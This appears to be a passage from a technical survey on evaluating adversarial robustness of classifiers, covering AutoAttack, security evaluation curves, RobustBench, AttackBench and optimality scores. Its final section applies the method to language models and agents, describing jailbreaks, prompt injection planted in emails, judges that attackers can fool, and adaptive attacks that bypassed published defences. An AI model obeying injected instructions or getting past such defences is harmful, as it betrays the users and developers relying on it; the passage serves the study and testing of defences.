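| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 9% | Unstable loss; discarded success; unfinished search; unlimited attack fails |
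| Random image transformations | 32% | 0% | Unstable loss; discarded success; unfinished search |
| Ensemble of varied networks | 48% | 0% | Unfinished search; unlimited attack fails |
| Detector that tests noise and distance to the boundary | 77% | 1% | Unfinished search; unlimited attack fails |
| JPEG compression of images | 74% | 1% | Transfer failure |
| Deep neural rejection | 75% | 3% | Unfinished search; unlimited attack fails |

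Other researchers had already broken most of these defences, so the experiment mainly tested whether the indicators would have caught known mistakes. The exception was deep neural rejection, which applies support vector machines to several layers of a network and rejects inputs that look unlike the training data. Biggio, Roli and colleagues had designed it, and nobody had reported a flaw in its evaluation. The original attack had not converged and sometimes got stuck among rejected inputs. Running more steps and steering the search away from those inputs exposed the defence's weakness.

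As a control, the researchers attacked an undefended network and an adversarially trained one, whose robust accuracies were 0% and 48%. No indicator triggered for either network, so a high robust accuracy does not trigger the indicators by itself.

The tests also flagged the group's earlier attack on MalConv, a neural network that detects Windows malware. For 12% of the files, the attack had found a version that evaded detection and then discarded it. The tests found no problem with the attack on a linear detector of Android malware, as expected, since the detector's gradient is the same everywhere.

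The indicators can also be a sign that a corrected attack is still too weak. After the remedies were applied to the attack on k-winners-take-all, the defence's accuracy was 9% and two indicators were still active. Tramèr and colleagues reduced accuracy to below 0.2% on their versions of that defence by averaging gradients over 20,000 random changes, ten times as many as in the corrected attack.

Pintor and colleagues also attacked six published classifiers, most of them from a public robustness benchmark. They called all six evaluations unreliable because attacks with an unlimited budget failed on at least 2 of the 10 inputs tried. This conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The failures show that the search can get stuck, but the researchers did not go on to find a better attack within the usual budget of 8/255, so the published accuracies could be nearly right. The researchers also stress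 that when no indicator triggers, the evaluator has ruled out only the six known kinds of failure.

### AutoAttack

Many evaluators use a standard set of attacks to avoid tuning their own. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack from four components:

1. APGD with cross-entropy loss is a version of PGD that sets its own step size. The first step is twice the budget. At fixed points in the search, the attack halves the step size if fewer than 75% of recent steps increased the loss, or if the best result has stalled. It then continues from the best input found so far.
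2. APGD with the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss runs the same search with another objective, aiming at nine wrong classes in turn.
3. FAB is a minimum-norm attack, which also aims at nine wrong classes.
4. Square Attack uses up to 5,000 queries and no gradients, so it can succeed where gradient masking stops the others.

The second loss is there because cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true class, can lose its gradient. Suppose a classifier gives its classes scores of 3, 1 and 0, and the first class is correct. These scores correspond to a probability of 0.84 for that class. Multiplying all scores by 100 changes no labels, but the probability becomes so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1 and the gradient to zero. The basic DLR loss is

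DLR = −(z_y − max over i ≠ y of z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

where z_y is the score of the true class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. It equals −(3 − 1)/(3 − 0) = −0.67 both before and after the multiplication. AutoAttack uses a variant that aims at a chosen class.

Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to test over 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the papers had reported in all but two cases, and more than 10% lower for 13 classifiers. They recommend AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, but do not present it as the strongest possible attack.

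A fixed set of attacks cannot replace an adaptive attack, because someone can always build a weak defence that happens to stop those particular attacks. Tramèr and colleagues point out that AutoAttack only partly succeeded against two of the defences they broke completely. It also cannot be applied directly to many systems that detect and reject attacks.

Pintor and colleagues saw the same problem when they ran the two APGD attacks separately. JPEG compression has no usable gradient, so they had to compute the attacks on the undefended network and transfer them. The transferred attacks left robust accuracies of 51% and 70%, compared with 1% for the corrected attack. Against deep neural rejection, the DLR version left a robust accuracy of 20%. That system gives nearly equal scores to inputs far from its training data, so the denominator of the loss comes close to zero and the attack no longer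 has a useful direction to follow.

The same standard attack can vary in strength from one code library to another. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) compared versions of APGD from different libraries on CIFAR-10. On a scale where 100% matches the best known results, one version scored 90.9% and another 26%. Evaluators should report which library and settings they used, and check the code on a classifier they know to be weak.

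### Can adaptive evaluation be automated?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that people have to design adaptive attacks by hand. Adaptive AutoAttack, published in 2021, automates part of this work by trying many combinations of attack settings and objectives. According to Pintor and colleagues, it finds somewhat lower robust accuracies than AutoAttack but needs far more computing time. Their own indicators automate much of the diagnosis, but the group found it hard to automate the choice of a new objective.

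The argument against a fixed set of attacks does not apply to a program that studies each defence and writes a new attack for it. Tramèr and colleagues worked roughly this way, reading each defence's paper and code, forming a hypothesis about its weak point and testing it. Language models that can read and write code make such a program more plausible than it was in 2020. Its failed attacks would need the same checks as a person's, since a program can also choose a poor objective or stop too early.

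### When to stop searching

No empirical test can show that the best attack has been found, but some evidence makes a much better one less likely. For the defence with one detector per class, Tramèr and colleagues gave several reasons for trusting their figure of 37%. The defence was simple and showed no sign of gradient masking, and their attack was also simple, which left less room for mistakes. Doubling the steps to 200 and using 10 random starts lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point.

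A mathematical proof can provide a lower limit on robust accuracy. For some classifiers, a verification method can prove that no change within the budget alters the label of a particular input. If it proves this for 30% of the test inputs, all of them correctly classified, and 55% are misclassified either from the start or after an attack, the true robust accuracy lies between 30% and 45%. Carlini and colleagues prefer proofs where they are available. When they wrote in 2019, though, most methods worked only for networks designed with proof in mind, and often covered far smaller budgets than the best unproven defences appeared to withstand. Such a proof also covers only the inputs tested, so it does not guarantee the same result on new ones.

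## Drawing and comparing security evaluation curves

In the last step of the Cagliari procedure, the evaluator repeats the attack at increasing strength and plots the classifier's accuracy at each strength as a security evaluation curve. Biggio and Roli illustrate the curve's purpose with two hypothetical classifiers. The one that is more accurate when not under attack loses accuracy faster as the attack grows stronger, so a designer who expects attacks may prefer the other.

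### A curve made of distances

For evasion attacks, let d(x) be the size of the smallest change that makes the classifier get input x wrong. If the classifier is wrong already, d(x) = 0. With n test inputs, the robust accuracy at budget ε is

ρ(ε) = (number of inputs with d(x) > ε) / n

At ε = 0 the curve shows the ordinary accuracy. It never rises, because an attacker with a larger budget can still make every smaller change. For most networks nobody can compute d(x) exactly, so the evaluator uses the smallest successful change that an attack has found. That change is at least as large as d(x), so the plotted curve lies on or above the true one.

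Linear classifiers are an exception because a formula gives the distance from an input to the boundary. For an input x with score g(x), the smallest ℓ2 change that reaches the boundary is |g(x)| divided by the ℓ2 norm of the weights, and the smallest ℓ∞ change is |g(x)| divided by their ℓ1 norm. With weights (3, 4) and a score of 10, the distances are 10/5 = 2 and 10/7 ≈ 1.43. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) prove in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* that changing the norm therefore only stretches a linear classifier's curve horizontally. The stretch factor can differ between classifiers, so two curves can cross under one norm but not under another.

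An evaluator can draw the curve by running a fixed-budget attack at, say, ten values of ε. This leaves gaps between the points, and the results can be inconsistent. For example, the attack might fool the classifier on an input at 4/255 but fail at 8/255. The evaluator should then count the input as misclassified at both budgets, since the change found at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255. With a minimum-norm attack, the evaluator can draw the whole curve by sorting the distances from one run. A poisoning curve needs more than one run, because the evaluator has to retrain the classifier for each amount of poisoned data.

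Biggio and Roli's objection that minimum-norm attacks reveal only an average does not apply to error rates taken from a curve built this way. If the distances are exact and ρ(0.5) = 60%, an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can cause errors on 40% of the inputs. Using the whole budget on each input may make the classifier more confident in its errors, but it cannot cause more of them.

The curve does not measure the classifier's confidence in its errors or how well attacks transfer from a surrogate to the real classifier. To account for confidence, the evaluator can draw a second curve that counts an attack as successful only when the wrong class leads by a chosen margin. Measuring transfer requires the evaluator to compute a maximum-confidence attack on the surrogate at each budget and test the real classifier's accuracy on the resulting samples.

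### When two curves cross

Suppose an evaluator tests two classifiers on ten inputs and finds these smallest distances, in increasing order:

- A: 0, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2
- B: 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7

Counting the distances above each budget gives the curves:

| Budget ε | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy of A | 90% | 70% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
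| Robust accuracy of B | 80% | 80% | 80% | 30% | 0% | 0% |

Classifier A leads at ε = 0, B leads by 40 points at ε = 0.4, and A leads by 40 points at ε = 0.8. Someone who reports results at only one of these budgets can make either classifier look much better.

Testing a few more budgets does not solve the problem in general. Risse and colleagues prove that for any two finite lists of budgets that share no value, there are data and two classifiers such that one classifier performs better at every budget on the first list and the other performs better at every budget on the second.

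They also found crossings on real data. They took small networks that other researchers had trained on CIFAR-10 by five methods and attacked them under the ℓ∞ norm. Converted from error rates, the robust accuracies were:

| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Robust loss function | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Wide margins with adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
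| Wide margins under two norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |
| Ordinary training | 40% | 1% | 0% |

Adversarial training ranked first among the four defences at 1/255 and last at 8/255. All three budgets are within the range that published papers use for CIFAR-10.

A curve can also show that a classifier has learned to resist one particular budget. Risse and colleagues used two data sets of small grey images to test classifiers trained to withstand ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.1. The slope of the curves changed at about 0.1. They suggest that training may have moved the decision boundaries just beyond the budget, which improves the score at 0.1 but helps little against slightly larger changes.

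*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed replacing measurements at single points with such curves, which the Cagliari group had already been drawing for years. Few researchers drew them at the time. Risse and colleagues found that 12 of 22 papers on robustness from leading conferences in 2019 and 2020 reported results for a single budget, and 5 examined a wide range of budgets.

### Sampling error

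With ten inputs, one input is worth 10 percentage points, so neither of the invented curves would mean much in practice. If an evaluator draws n inputs at random and measures a robust accuracy p, its standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

When p = 50%, the standard error is 5 percentage points with 100 inputs, 1.6 with 1,000 and 0.5 with 10,000. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate.

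Comparing two classifiers on the same inputs is more precise than these figures imply, because only inputs on which their results differ affect the comparison. Suppose that, under attack, only the first classifier is correct on 60 of 1,000 inputs and only the second is correct on another 40. The first is then 2 percentage points more accurate, with a standard error of 1.0 point. With a separate sample of 1,000 inputs for each classifier, the standard error would be about 2.2 points when both accuracies are near 50%.

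These intervals hold for one budget chosen in advance. An evaluator who searches the whole curve for a budget at which one classifier leads needs a wider margin, because some gaps will appear by chance. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives a band for the whole curve. With 1,000 inputs and 95% confidence, the band extends 4.3 percentage points above and below the measured curve.

The band covers only sampling error, which comes from the choice of inputs and can push a curve up or down. A weak attack always leaves the curve too high, and testing more inputs does not correct this.

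### The area under a curve is an average

One way to rank many classifiers is to reduce each curve to the area under it. The area is 0.56 for A and 0.49 for B, so A ranks higher. Each area is also the mean of the distances d(x) over the n inputs, because each input adds 1/n to the height of the curve until ε reaches d(x), and so contributes a strip of area d(x)/n.

An area score is thus an average of the kind that Biggio and Roli warned about. In this example, the four inputs that withstand changes of 0.9 or more contribute 0.42 of A's 0.56. The median distance, the budget at which attacks succeed on half the inputs, gives the opposite ranking, with 0.35 for A and 0.6 for B. Carlini and colleagues list both the mean and the median among the common definitions of robustness, so two researchers could each follow accepted practice and disagree about which classifier is better.

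The area also depends on where the measurement stops. If no attacker can make a change larger than 0.5, the evaluator should ignore the rest of the curve. Up to 0.5, the areas are 0.34 for A and 0.40 for B, so B ranks higher.

Another reason very large budgets stop being meaningful is that the change may alter what the picture shows. To find a scale for the budget, Risse and colleagues measured the distances between images from different classes. In a sample of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, the closest such pair was 0.27 apart under the ℓ∞ norm. They take this as the budget at and above which every classifier must lose some accuracy or some robustness.

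The conflict begins at half that distance, because an image midway between the two is within 0.135 of both, and any label the classifier gives it is wrong for at least one of them. For CIFAR-10 this limit is about 34/255, four times the usual budget. In a collection of German traffic signs, the closest pair was only 0.07 apart, so the limit is about 9/255. A budget well below the limit for one data set can therefore be close to the limit for another.

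### RobustBench and the case for a single budget

The best-known public ranking reports only one point on each security evaluation curve. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is a leaderboard that runs AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks, on every submitted classifier at one fixed budget for each dataset and norm. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, the budgets are 8/255 under ℓ∞ and 0.5 under ℓ2. For ImageNet, the ℓ∞ budget is 4/255. The published description covers more than 120 evaluations. If an outside researcher finds a stronger attack on a listed classifier, the leaderboard also shows the lower accuracy.

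Croce and colleagues use a fixed budget and a shared attack so that results are comparable. Before RobustBench, researchers often tried new attacks on the same two well-known classifiers, and those who proposed new defences chose the attacks used to test them. The budgets are also small enough that the true label should stay the same. Croce and colleagues criticize an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC, for using excessively large changes and for testing classifiers against attacks they had not been trained to resist.

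Carlini and colleagues support part of this argument. If a designer claims that a classifier withstands ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5, an attack that makes a larger change does not refute the claim, though it may be worth knowing about. Stating a budget makes the claim precise enough for others to test. It also takes less work to search thoroughly for attacks at one budget than at ten.

RobustBench is reliable partly because it excludes classifiers that AutoAttack handles badly. A classifier must have gradients that are generally not zero, always give the same output for the same input, and use no optimization loop when it classifies. AutoAttack also issues a warning if its gradient-free attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient-based attacks have finished, since this suggests gradient masking. This rule came from one defence whose designers had reported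 52.4% robust accuracy. AutoAttack measured 18.5%, and running the gradient-free attack from 30 starting points instead of one reduced that to 7.4%.

Small gaps between leaderboard scores may not be reliable. In the leaderboard's published description, the top two ℓ∞ entries for CIFAR-10 scored 66.56% and 65.87%. Each score is measured on 10,000 test images and has a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points. Without results for individual images, a reader cannot tell whether the two entries would rank in the same order on new ones.

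*VanillaBench* (2026) still describes RobustBench as the most widely used benchmark of its kind, but notes that RobustBench provides no undefended classifiers as a reference. Readers therefore cannot see how much a defence reduces ordinary accuracy, as measured by the gap between the curves of the defended and undefended classifiers at ε = 0. *VanillaBench* finds that recent defences have narrowed this gap, but that it remains substantial, especially on CIFAR-100.

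Croce and colleagues state that a good score does not guarantee safety in real use. Testing at the fixed budget can show which training method best withstands changes of up to 8/255, but not which classifier a designer should prefer when attackers may make changes of 4/255 or 12/255.

### Scoring the attacks with AttackBench

A security evaluation curve is only as reliable as the attack used to compute it. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, including Biggio and Roli, 2024) compared 102 implementations of gradient-based attacks on five CIFAR-10 classifiers, and a selection of these on four ImageNet classifiers. Each attack was allowed 2,000 queries (forward or backward passes) per input, and the software recorded the best change each attack found. After the last permitted query, the software returned only correct labels and zero gradients, so the attack could finish running but make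 no further progress.

To get distances from fixed-budget attacks, the software first had to search for the smallest budget at which each attack succeeds on each input. Under ℓ∞, the search starts at a budget of 1/255 and doubles it after a failure or halves it after a success until the attack has both failed and succeeded. It then repeatedly tests the midpoint between the largest budget that failed and the smallest that succeeded. For example, an attack that needs 5/255 on some input would fail at 1, 2 and 4 (in units of 1/255), succeed at 8 and 6, and then succeed at 5. The 2,000 queries are shared across the ten steps of the search.

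For each input, Cinà and colleagues took the smallest distance that any of the attacks had found. The curve drawn from these distances is the attack frontier, the lowest curve that the whole pool of attacks can produce together. They score an attack by how closely its own curve approaches the frontier. Later work calls this score the Attack Optimality Index (AOI):

AOI = (ρ(0)·ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (ρ(0)·ε₀ − area under the frontier)

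Here ε₀ is the smallest budget at which the frontier reaches zero. The product ρ(0)·ε₀ is the area under the curve if the attack never succeeded. An attack that fails at every budget up to ε₀ scores 0, and one that matches the frontier scores 1.

Suppose the ten distances for classifier A above are the frontier. Then ρ(0)·ε₀ = 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 and the frontier's area is 0.56. Now suppose an attack finds the same distances except on two inputs, where it needs 0.6 instead of 0.3. Its area is 0.62, so its AOI is (1.08 − 0.62)/(1.08 − 0.56) = 0.88. The division is needed because a raw area depends on the classifier's ordinary accuracy and robustness, so averaging raw areas over several classifiers would not be meaningful.

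No attack matched the frontier on every classifier. These were the best average scores on CIFAR-10:

| Norm | Best attack | AOI |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero | 98.4% |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD | 93.2% |
| ℓ2 | DDN, level with APGD | 92.9% |
| ℓ∞ | APGD aimed at several wrong classes in turn | 97.6% |

APGD is a fixed-budget attack, so either kind of attack can produce good curves if the search over budgets is efficient. However, under ℓ1 on ImageNet, APGD scored 98% to PDPGD's 97.3% but took three times as long. One library's version of a boundary attack succeeded on only 38–43% of CIFAR-10 inputs even with no limit on the change, a clear sign that the search was failing.

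The benchmark also explains why the two versions of APGD mentioned earlier scored 90.9% and 26% under ℓ1. The weaker version starts from five random points by default and the stronger from one, so the weaker version used up its queries before it could try smaller budgets. Its low score therefore results from its default setting combined with the query limit, and it might do much better with more queries.

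The inventors' own code can also perform worse than another implementation. On ImageNet, the original APGD code scored 36.2% under ℓ2 and 39.1% under ℓ∞, while a library version scored 95.9% and 97%. Cinà and colleagues observed that the two versions used different loss functions.

In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, their 2025 summary of this work, Cinà and colleagues conclude that σ-zero, DDN, PDPGD and APGD consistently do best. They object to the usual success rate because an attack may do well at one ε and badly at another. They also note that the European AI Act sets robustness requirements for high-risk systems, and warn that a certificate based on a weak attack may be invalid.

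A high AOI means that an attack comes close to the best of the attacks tested, all of which use gradients. Against a classifier with masked gradients, every attack in the pool could fail in the same way, and the frontier would then be far too high.

### Building a set of attacks within a query limit

In July 2026 the Cagliari group proposed a replacement for AutoAttack based on this scoring method. *Adversarial Frontiers* objects that AutoAttack uses only one budget, does not indicate how close it has come to the worst case, and does not let users trade accuracy for computing time.

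The team collected 30 defended classifiers, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, and tested each on 1,000 images under all four norms. Every attack could make up to 1,000 queries per run. The pool also included extra runs from random starting points and runs aimed at each of the nine most likely wrong classes.

A greedy algorithm then chose which runs to keep. It starts with no attacks and considers every permitted way of giving one run more queries, in steps of 100. It picks the option with the largest gain in average AOI per added query. For example, it would choose a gain of 2 points for 400 queries over a gain of 3 points for 1,000. It repeats this until it reaches the query limit or no option raises the average AOI. The team used limits of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per input. Each larger set contains the smaller one, so an evaluator can start with the smallest set and extend the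 same run later.

The algorithm chose the sets using 17 of the classifiers, and the team tested them on the other 13. The average AOI of the two groups never differed by more than 0.4 points, so the chosen sets do not depend much on the classifiers used to build them. Tripling the queries from 4,000 to 12,000 raised the average on those 13 classifiers from 97.8% to 98.9% under ℓ1, from 98.8% to 99.6% under ℓ2 and from 99.3% to 99.6% under ℓ∞.

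The comparison with AutoAttack on those 13 classifiers depends on whether one looks at the whole curve or at the standard budget:

| Norm | Whole curve: new set at least as strong | Standard budget: new set at least as strong | Average robust accuracy at the standard budget, compared with AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
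| ℓ∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

Lower robust accuracy means a stronger attack. Under ℓ2, the new set is substantially stronger than AutoAttack in some cases. On one ImageNet classifier, AutoAttack left 20.3% of the images correctly classified, and the new set left 15.5%.

At the standard ℓ∞ budget, which most published comparisons use, AutoAttack remains slightly better. It was stronger on eight of the 13 classifiers and tied on four. It also used fewer queries, between 192 and 6,691 per input depending on the classifier, compared with up to 12,000 for the new set. But each AutoAttack run gives only one point on the curve, so an evaluator who wants ten points has to run it ten times. The team's algorithm was designed to do well over whole curves, which puts it at some disadvantage in a test at a single budget.

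The whole-curve column can misstate AutoAttack's strength because it relies on interpolation. AutoAttack does not return distances, so the team ran it at ten budgets for each classifier and joined the points with straight lines. Where the true curve drops quickly and then flattens, a straight line passes above it and makes AutoAttack look weaker than it is; where the curve bends the other way, AutoAttack looks stronger. Under ℓ∞ the scores are often as close as 99.5% and 99.6%, so interpolation error could change which is higher. The larger gaps under ℓ2, up to nearly 5 points, are harder to explain this way.

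Like AttackBench, the new sets contain only attacks that use gradients. *Adversarial Frontiers* acknowledges that they will misjudge defences with masked gradients or non-differentiable parts. AutoAttack's gradient-free component gives it some protection against this problem. The method needs only a distance for each input from an attack, so the team could add gradient-free attacks later. Until then, an evaluator can run a new set and AutoAttack and keep the smaller distance for each input.

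### Ranking defences without choosing a budget

*Adversarial Frontiers* ranks the defences by a second score, the Defense Optimality Index (DOI). For each input, the team takes the largest distance that any defence achieves against the 12,000-query attack set. These distances form the defence frontier, the curve of an imaginary classifier that matches the best defence on each input. A classifier's DOI is the area under its curve divided by the area under this frontier.

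If the lists of distances for A and B above cover the ten inputs in the same order, the frontier consists of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, with an area of 0.66. The DOI is 0.56/0.66 = 85% for A and 0.49/0.66 = 74% for B. Adding a third, stronger classifier would lower both scores but leave A ahead of B, because all scores have the same denominator.

The DOI therefore ranks defences exactly as their mean distances do. It avoids choosing a single ε by giving every budget equal weight, up to the point where the last input in the pool fails. This equal weighting can favour a classifier for resisting changes larger than any attacker would make. *Adversarial Frontiers* acknowledges that the area, as an average, hides where on the curve a defence is strong, and recommends that practitioners also consider which budgets matter for their own use.

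How much the ranking changes depends on the norm. The team ranked the defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack at ten budgets. Under ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 defences moved by at least five places, and under ℓ∞ on ImageNet all 10 moved by at least two. Some of this movement may be noise, because the standard error with 1,000 images is up to 1.6 percentage points and many defences have nearly equal accuracies at very large or very small budgets.

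Some changes are too large for that. These are five of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences under ℓ2, with ranks worked out from the published scores:

| Defence | Norm it was trained against | AutoAttack at 0.5 | Rank | DOI | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C11 | ℓ2 | 77.1% | 1 | 82.0% | 1 |
| C19 | ℓ∞ | 71.1% | 4 | 59.5% | 8 |
| C4 | ℓ∞ | 70.9% | 5 | 58.3% | 9 |
| C8 | ℓ1 | 62.2% | 14 | 73.9% | 3 |
| C9 | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 58.9% | 16 | 60.4% | 7 |

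At a budget of 0.5, C19 leads C9 by 12 points. Their curves cross at a larger budget, and C9 has slightly more area under its curve. If attackers stay within 0.5, the leaderboard's order is correct, and the DOI would mislead the designer by favoring C9.

Under ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, by contrast, ranking the same 20 defences by DOI instead of by accuracy at 8/255 moves none of them by more than two places. The team found only one pair of defences, on ImageNet, whose ℓ∞ curves cross beyond the standard budget. The case against single-budget rankings is therefore much stronger for ℓ2 than for ℓ∞, the norm that researchers use most.

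Changing the norm affects the ranking more than changing the score does. C6, which was trained against ℓ∞ attacks, has the highest DOI under that norm but ranks in the bottom half under the other three. C8 is among the top three under ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2, but sixteenth under ℓ∞. On ImageNet, three related defences rank near the top under every norm, so broad robustness is possible. However, a score under one norm is no evidence of it.

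More queries can only lower a plotted curve, and *Adversarial Frontiers* uses this to save computing time. After 4,000 queries per input, C9's ℓ∞ curve already lay entirely below C6's curve after 12,000. The team concludes that C9 is less robust at every perturbation budget and that an evaluator can reject it without running the other 8,000 queries.

This is a sensible way to save effort, but it doesn't prove that C6 is more robust. Although further queries cannot raise C9's curve, a stronger attack might still lower C6's, which is also only an upper limit on accuracy. To prove this at a given budget, the evaluator would need a lower limit on C6's accuracy there, which only a verification method can provide.

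## Applying the method to language models and agents

A language model responds to text with text, and an agent is a language model that also acts through tools, such as an email account or a web browser. Two kinds of evasion attack on these systems get most of the attention. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get output that the developer trained the model not to produce. In a prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in something, such as an email, that the agent will read while working for someone else.

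The Cagliari procedure can describe both language models and agents, but some of its steps become much harder to carry out. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that attacks on language models are harder to define, search for and evaluate than attacks on classifiers. They warn that another decade of research may bring little meaningful progress.

### Goals and knowledge

The attacker's goal still fits the general formula. A model's output is usually partly random, so the same input can succeed on one run and fail on the next, and the objective becomes a probability:

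A(x′) = P(the output or action serves the attacker, given input x′)

An evaluator can often define exactly what counts as a successful prompt injection. The security company Gray Swan, for example, tests whether agents leak private data, destroy data, compromise a system or make unintended payments. The distinction between error-generic and error-specific attacks also applies to agents, since one attacker may accept any harmful action while another wants one particular payment.

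The notation θ = (D, X, f, w) needs few changes. Someone attacking a model with public weights knows w and f but usually not the training data D, which developers seldom release. Someone attacking a model through a company's interface sees only its outputs, but can prepare attacks using a public model as a surrogate. For an agent, the evaluator should also state whether the attacker knows the developer's hidden instructions, the available tools, the user's task and any filters on inputs and outputs. Companies often update their models without announcing it, as Rando and colleagues point out, so each result should be reported with the model version and date.

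### Why a norm does not work as a budget

In image classification, the correct label depends on the input. Replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog changes the correct label, so it doesn't reveal an error in the classifier. Researchers therefore required the altered picture to stay close to the original. A jailbreak has no original input that it must resemble. If a model should never give instructions for a weapon, any input that produces them is a successful attack, however long or strange.

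Part of the capability model still applies to language models and agents. The evaluator can specify where the attacker may write, just as a box constraint can fix the background of a photograph. For example, an outsider who plants text in an email cannot change the user's request or the developer's instructions. But the evaluator has no natural measure of how far the planted text may differ from an ordinary email.

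Even without a distance limit, some inputs should not count as successful attacks. For example, a model that repeats harmful text supplied by the user has given that user nothing new. Rando and colleagues find no general standard for excluding such cases, so each evaluator has to write their own.

### Judging whether an attack worked

A classifier's test data come with labels, but someone has to read a language model's answer to decide whether it is harmful. Evaluators usually use another language model, called a judge, for this. Rando and colleagues list several problems with this approach. Judges are less reliable than people, and many count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if its content is harmless. Attackers can also fool judges. And if a defence filters outputs in much the same way as the judge, it can get a nearly perfect score while missing everything the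 judge misses.

If a judge recognizes a share t of the real successes and wrongly flags a share f of the failures, an attack with true success rate a has a measured rate of

t·a + f·(1 − a)

With t = 90%, f = 5% and a true rate of 10%, the measured rate is 13.5%. An evaluator who has estimated t and f by checking the judge against human readers can solve for the true rate, a, provided the attack does not change the judge's error rates.

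A judge's errors matter more when the attacker gets several attempts and needs only one success. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of failed attempts as successes, independently each time, the measured success rate after 15 attempts would be 14% even if no attack worked. When testing agents, evaluators can avoid much of this problem by checking what the agent did, for instance whether it sent an email. That requires a realistic test environment, which is expensive to build.

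The evaluator also needs tests without attacks, since a model that refuses every request would resist every jailbreak. These tests have to measure more than the single accuracy number used for a classifier, because a general-purpose model has to stay useful for an open-ended range of tasks.

### Simpler problems or realistic ones?

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) independently reached a similar diagnosis in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*. They note that some benchmarks combine different kinds of harm into one score. For example, a test might count reproducing copyrighted text as a failure even when a model's developer never tried to prevent it. The score then mixes the model's resistance to attack with its developer's choices about how it should behave.

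They also explain why evaluators can no longer check an attack by removing its distance limit. Attacks on language models already have no such limit, and automated ones still often fail. Gradients are less useful for text because it consists of discrete symbols, and when both papers were written, people still found stronger attacks than automated searches did. When an automated attack fails, an evaluator therefore can't easily tell whether the model is robust or the search is weak.

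Schwinn and colleagues propose studying smaller problems with measurable outcomes. One is to test only for slurs, which software can detect much more easily than harm in general. Another is to train a model to withhold a secret key unless it receives one predetermined input. The evaluator then knows that a successful input exists, so an attack that doesn't find one has missed it. This provides the missing check on the attack without needing a judge to assess the model's output.

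A defence that does well in a simplified test may still fail in real use. Schwinn and colleagues accept this risk and acknowledge that people studying complete systems have found serious weaknesses that automated attacks missed. They present simpler tests as an addition to realistic ones. Rando and colleagues similarly argue that a demonstration on a vaguely defined problem is worthwhile if it reveals a real danger, but that research meant to build understanding should use well-defined problems.

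Rando and colleagues also respond to some more optimistic views. One is that the field has finally moved from artificial problems to real ones. This view has merit, since Gilmer and colleagues had already shown that a small norm rarely matches what limits an attacker. But with language models, researchers lost a shared budget that, though unrealistic, let them compare results and search for attacks efficiently. Another view is that newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues reply that this may be true of average attacks while the worst case has barely improved.

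Schwinn and colleagues expected fewer independent retests of defences for language models than for image classifiers, because attacks on language models take so much time and computing power. Later the same year, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, used adaptive attacks to bypass 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

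### What to increase instead of distance

To measure attack strength for a language model, an evaluator can use:

- the number of attempts, meaning finished attacks that reach the real target;
- the number of queries, meaning all calls to the target or a surrogate while preparing the attack;
- the cost of the attack in computing power and people's time;
- the share of the input that the attacker writes.

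These measures can differ widely for the same attack. An attacker who prepares on a surrogate may use thousands of queries and then need only one attempt on the real system. A limit on failed attempts would not stop that attacker, though it would stop one who has to experiment on the system itself. Schwinn and colleagues include computing effort in the attacker's capability, but a curve that counts only computing power omits the work of human experts, as query counts did in the phishing contest.

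The share of the input is the closest substitute for a perturbation budget. Fujiyama and Shamim (2026), in *Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing*, used it to test software that scans computer systems for weaknesses. Such software reads a system's response to decide whether it has found a real weakness, so someone who controls part of the response may be able to forge a confirmation. Their budget α is the fraction of the response that the attacker may write, and their curve is

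F(α) = share of cases in which some forged text within the budget produces a false confirmation

They include only cases that the software judged correctly before the attack. They tested 147 cases at 13 budgets and summarized each curve by its breakpoint, the budget at which the curve completes half of its total rise. A fixed rule that searched the response for certain text had a breakpoint of 2%, or about 6 characters in a response of median length. The median breakpoint for language-model judges was 50%, or about 157 characters.

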